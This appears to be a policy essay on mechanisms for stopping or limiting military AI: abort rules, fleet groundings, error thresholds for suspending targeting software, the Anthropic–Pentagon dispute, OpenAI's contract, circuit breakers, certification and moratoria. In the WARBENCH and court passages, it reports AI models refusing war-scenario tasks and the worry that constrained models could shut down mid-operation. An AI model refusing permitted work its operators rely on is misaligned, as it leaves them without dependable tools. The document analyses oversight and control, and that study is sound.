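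The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 set a compromise between stopping and searching alone. It barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from picking new targets after losing contact, but let them finish an attack on a target an operator had already selected. This is reasonable when a drone is 20 seconds from impact, because little can change in that time. It becomes less reasonable as guidance modules gain range and the final unsupervised stretch grows to a minute or two. A time limit starting when the link fails would keep the risk small, though an army would lose some of the range it had paid for.

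An enemy can also try to trigger an abort. Encryption makes it difficult to forge the command. Software that breaks off an attack when it recognises a red cross is easier to fool, because soldiers can paint one on an ammunition truck. That is a war crime, but the threat of prosecution will not always deter it. An operator could overrule the abort after looking at the camera image, but only if the link to the weapon still works.

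### How armed forces ground aircraft

On 29 November 2023 an American V-22 Osprey aircraft crashed off the Japanese island of Yakushima, killing all eight airmen aboard. Early evidence pointed to a mechanical failure that could affect other Ospreys, so on 6 December the military grounded the whole fleet of about 400. Naval Air Systems Command, which is responsible for the aircraft's airworthiness, issued the order for all the services.

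Ospreys began flying again in March 2024 with extra inspections and limits on how they could fly. By then, engineers knew which part had failed but not exactly why. In August, the Air Force published its investigation and blamed a cracked gear in a gearbox and the crew's decision to keep flying despite repeated warnings. After another Osprey had a similar failure in New Mexico that November, the military paused flights again. When flights resumed, it put extra restrictions on aircraft whose gearboxes had not yet flown a set number of hours.

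The second pause suggests that the military returned the aircraft to service before it had solved the problem. But the military had several advantages that are usually missing with a targeting model. Everyone could see that the aircraft had crashed. One command could ground all of them in a day, and maintenance records showed which aircraft carried which gearbox. The Air Force also runs two investigations after a serious accident, a public one and one that lets witnesses speak in confidence so that they will admit mistakes.

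### What grounding a model would require

No published American procedure does the same for a recognition model or a targeting program. A commander can tell units to stop using one, and the Pentagon's ethical principles call for the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. But the principles don't specify whom a drone crew should call or when the person who answers should act.

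Reports are needed first, and the Senate's proposed incident repository would help to collect them. But crews can't report errors they don't know about, and they may keep quiet about others if a report could lead to punishment. A confidential channel like the Air Force's would make it safer to report honestly.

Someone must then decide how many errors are too many. Suppose an army tolerates a drone that hits the wrong target in 1 per cent of attacks. Each month it checks a random sample of 200 attacks against other evidence, and it suspends the software if six or more were wrong. If the true error rate is still 1 per cent, the army will suspend the software needlessly in about 1.6 per cent of months. If snow or a bad update has raised the rate to 5 per cent, it will suspend the software about 94 per cent of the time. Setting such a threshold is easier than finding out what 200 drones hit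 behind enemy lines.

An official with authority over every unit that uses the model must also be able to act on the result. If the same model runs in an Army drone and a Navy one, a fault that the Army finds should stop both.

Finally, units need something to use while the software is suspended. If the latest update caused the fault, the quickest option is to go back to the previous version, provided someone has kept it and it still runs on the drone. This won't help if the enemy has built a new decoy, because the old version wasn't trained to recognise it either. Crews would then have to fly by hand or use cable-guided drones. They need to keep practising both, because an army that has lost those skills will be reluctant to suspend the software.

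### The Navy's drone boats

The US Navy's tests of uncrewed boats in 2025 led to the pause of a programme, or at least of one contract. Reuters reported in August that a boat had stalled during a test off California in July. While officials were trying to fix its software, another boat hit it, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. A few weeks earlier, an uncrewed boat had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The support boat's captain went into the water but survived. Reuters' source blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and outside control software.

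According to Reuters, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, then indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. L3Harris said it stood by its product's safety. The Wall Street Journal later reported that more than a dozen boats running software from another company, Anduril, had failed and stopped moving during a separate exercise in May.

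The contract pause is encouraging because officials acted on test results before the boats were used in war. But it covered only one supplier, and officials published no conditions for ending it. The faults were also much easier to notice than a wrong label on a screen.

The accidents also show that an abort function can create a hazard. A boat that stalls after a software fault is an obstacle to every other vessel nearby, so designers have to test what happens after the stop as well as whether the stop works.

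### Anthropic's refusal

A supplier can also try to limit how the military uses its product. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives a largely undisputed history of the best-known attempt. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

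On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that their concerns were "understandable", but that the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave them three days to agree. If they refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which allows the government to exclude a company from defence contracts, or perhaps use a wartime production law to force the company to supply Claude without the limits.

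In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused on 26 February. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to power them and the necessary guardrails did not exist. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

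The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some, and Hegseth announced the designation. The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which ruled differently.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that the Pentagon had misunderstood how the technology worked and had given Anthropic no chance to correct the mistake, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the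 definition of a risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s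 Case Next?*, 2026). No decision had been reported by early December.

### Could Anthropic have stopped anything?

Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the court majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

Judge Lin of the District Court found that the limits on military use existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

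These descriptions are compatible, because a contract cannot interrupt an attack but training can make a model refuse a task. In the WARBENCH experiment, Claude refused some of the war scenarios and OpenAI's model refused more than twice as many. Unexpected refusals are therefore a problem for military planners, and not only with Anthropic's models.

The dispute also shows how slowly a military can withdraw a model once its staff depend on it. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that American forces used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after talks had collapsed. A government lawyer said the Pentagon intended to finish removing them by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*. That is seven months after the president's order, whereas the Ospreys stopped flying in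 a day. Nobody had reported a dangerous fault in Claude, and the Pentagon might have moved faster if someone had. But it had officially called the model a national security risk and still could not do without it during a war.

### Who should decide

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and their commanders decide how to fight, within the law, and that a company should not add its own rules. A commander who plans an operation around a tool has to know it will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, says that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. The problem would grow with the number of suppliers, since each could forbid different tasks.

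The Pentagon also said it did not want the use that Anthropic had refused. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no wish to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, accepting the limit would have made little difference to the Pentagon at the time, and the dispute was mainly about whether a supplier may set such a limit. By November, the official description of the limits was broader. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, told CNBC that Anthropic barred battlefield management and weapons development. Judge Lin's order describes only two remaining restrictions in the negotiations, and neither is that broad.

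Anthropic accepts that operational decisions belong to the military. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) writes that the two exceptions limit broad areas of use and give the company no role in particular operations. Anthropic argued that it knew how its models fail, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon may buy AI from any supplier it likes. The lawsuits therefore concern how far the government may punish a company that refuses, and neither court tested whether Claude could safely guide a weapon.

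The Pentagon is right that permanent rules about weapons should not be left to a company, because voters cannot remove its managers, who may change their minds when a large contract is at stake. But "any lawful use" is a weak safeguard against striking the wrong targets, because the law sets no maximum error rate. When the maker of a system warns that it is not reliable enough, officials ought to answer with test results. Congress could settle the question for both sides by writing a standard into law.

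### OpenAI's agreement

The Pentagon soon had another supplier after the refusal. Within hours of the designation, OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists a ban on using its technology to direct autonomous weapons among the company's "red lines". The company keeps its models in data centres, runs its own safety software and has security-cleared engineers working with the government. OpenAI can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms.

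The contract wording that OpenAI published is narrower than the red line. It bars the model from being used to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where the law or the Pentagon's own rules require human control. The directive requires appropriate human judgement but permits autonomous weapons, so the clause may exclude little. OpenAI says that the contract refers to the rules as they stand today, which would protect it if the Pentagon relaxed them. In the published extract, however, the 2023 date appears only in a sentence on testing. That sentence could still be useful because it requires rigorous testing in realistic environments before deployment, and this requirement might still apply if the directive were weakened, provided OpenAI were willing to enforce it.

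OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon needs the model on board, which a contract limited to data centres rules out. Transformer reports several objections, including that a drone can make split-second judgements with its own small model while a large model in a data centre does much of the work leading up to the attack. A source told The Verge that OpenAI's monitoring software could not confirm whether a person had reviewed a target, and could not block a use the government considered lawful. The data-centre rule makes it harder to put OpenAI's model inside a drone, but does little to prevent the model from drawing up a list of targets for one.

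OpenAI has more technical means to interrupt use than Anthropic had, because it runs the safety software itself. It may lose those means under the White House's June memorandum, which is intended to stop suppliers from disabling military AI.

### Circuit breakers

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones share index fell by more than 9 per cent within minutes as trading algorithms reacted to one another. Stock exchanges already halted all trading when the whole market moved too fast, and after the crash they added automatic halts for single stocks. *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, proposes similar pauses for war. Countries would agree on a measure of escalation, based for example on the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. If that measure rose too quickly, AI systems on all sides would pause or scale back attacks. Surveillance would continue so that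 commanders could see what was happening.

The writers recognise that an exchange can halt every trader at once, while nobody has that power over two armies. They would rely on an arms treaty instead, citing the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent. Inspectors can count barrels of a nerve agent, but limits on software would be harder to verify because an army could remove a few lines of code after the inspectors had left.

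An aggressor could also stay just below the threshold, or seize an island in an hour and rely on the breaker to stop the counterattack. The writers answer that the measure could include subtler kinds of aggression and that defenders could be allowed a proportionate response. They accept that a defender might lose some ground, which they consider better than a wider war. Few governments would sign a treaty on those terms if they expected to be the defender.

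An army could put a circuit breaker on its own weapons without a treaty. Suppose the drones in one sector usually find 20 targets a day, and on the first morning of snow they report 150. The software could stop them from attacking until a person had approved each target. This would catch errors that every copy of a model makes at once. An enemy could trip the breaker with 130 decoys, but without it those decoys might have used up 130 drones. The enemy would gain more by tripping it just before an assault. To limit that gain, the army can keep the threshold secret, confine each breaker to one sector, and require human approval instead of switching the drones off.

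### A minimum time to decide

ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule and notify Congress, and defences against fast threats would be exempt. The group bases the figure partly on research with drivers of automated cars. It says this research shows that people need at least about three seconds to form even a basic picture of a situation, and gain little after seven.

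The proposal does not make clear whether the weapon fires or holds its fire if the operator does nothing for five seconds. ARI says that the rule would make human approval the norm, which implies that the weapon would hold its fire. In that case, an enemy could stop attacks by jamming the link, and a commander's waiver would allow the unsupervised attack that the rule was meant to prevent.

Delay also gives a target time to escape, since a truck at 60 kilometres an hour covers 83 metres in five seconds. This objection is fairly weak for drones. A drone that needs a minute to reach its target can show the operator a picture on the way, so the five seconds add no delay.

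The proposed five-second minimum would probably not prevent many mistakes. ARI itself writes that operators cannot meaningfully overrule a machine in ten seconds or less. It says that the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had less than ten seconds, but the Royal Air Force's inquiry put the time at about a minute, and the crew still got it wrong. Patriot would probably be exempt anyway. Israeli officers reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender, four times the proposed minimum. ARI accepts that operators also need training and a display that shows the reasons for a recommendation. For planned strikes, requiring a second source for each target would prevent more mistakes than requiring a minimum time.

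### Certification before purchase

ARI's other proposal would hold back a purchase until the supplier showed that its system was robust and that people could oversee it. Each system would come with a "model card" listing its training data, the conditions in which testers had validated it, its known failures and its unsuitable uses. ARI gives the example of Maven, whose early vision software was trained on images of the Middle East. When Americans tried to follow refugees in Ukraine with it in 2022, it was of little use until developers added pictures of Ukraine. The users would have known to expect this if a card had named the regions in the training data.

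An enemy gains from the wait because it can field new systems in the meantime. It would gain even more from a stolen card, which lists the conditions in which the weapon fails. The Pentagon can classify the cards, as it does other test reports. It can also certify a system quickly for a narrow use, such as daylight operation over open ground, and widen the certificate as results arrive.

Updates are a bigger difficulty, because a certificate issued before the contract describes a model that the supplier may replace within weeks. The contract would therefore have to require a new card for each significant version. Independent testers would also have to check the supplier's claims, since certification could otherwise become a formality, but the Pentagon's operational testing office has lost about half its staff.

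### A moratorium

A moratorium would stop governments from fielding a class of weapon for a fixed time or until they met a condition. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked states to suspend the testing, production and use of lethal autonomous robots until they had agreed on rules for them. More than 1,000 researchers went further in a 2015 open letter that urged the UN to ban autonomous weapons, according to Transformer. Anthropic's position resembles a moratorium by one supplier, because the company objects to fully autonomous weapons only until they are reliable enough.

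An enemy can exploit a moratorium by preparing in secret. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed with a large series of tests that it had planned during the moratorium. Other countries could detect those explosions, but an autonomous mode may be only a software setting, which a government could install on thousands of drones without anyone outside noticing.

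Supporters can answer by narrowing the moratorium to fielding. Research and testing would continue, so a country that observed it would not start from nothing if an enemy broke it. The moratorium could also exempt ships' defences against missiles and cover only weapons that target people or search for targets where civilians live. An army would lose little by waiting for weapons it could not yet trust in those places. Ukraine would probably still refuse, because it is already losing soldiers and drones to an enemy that would not observe the pause.
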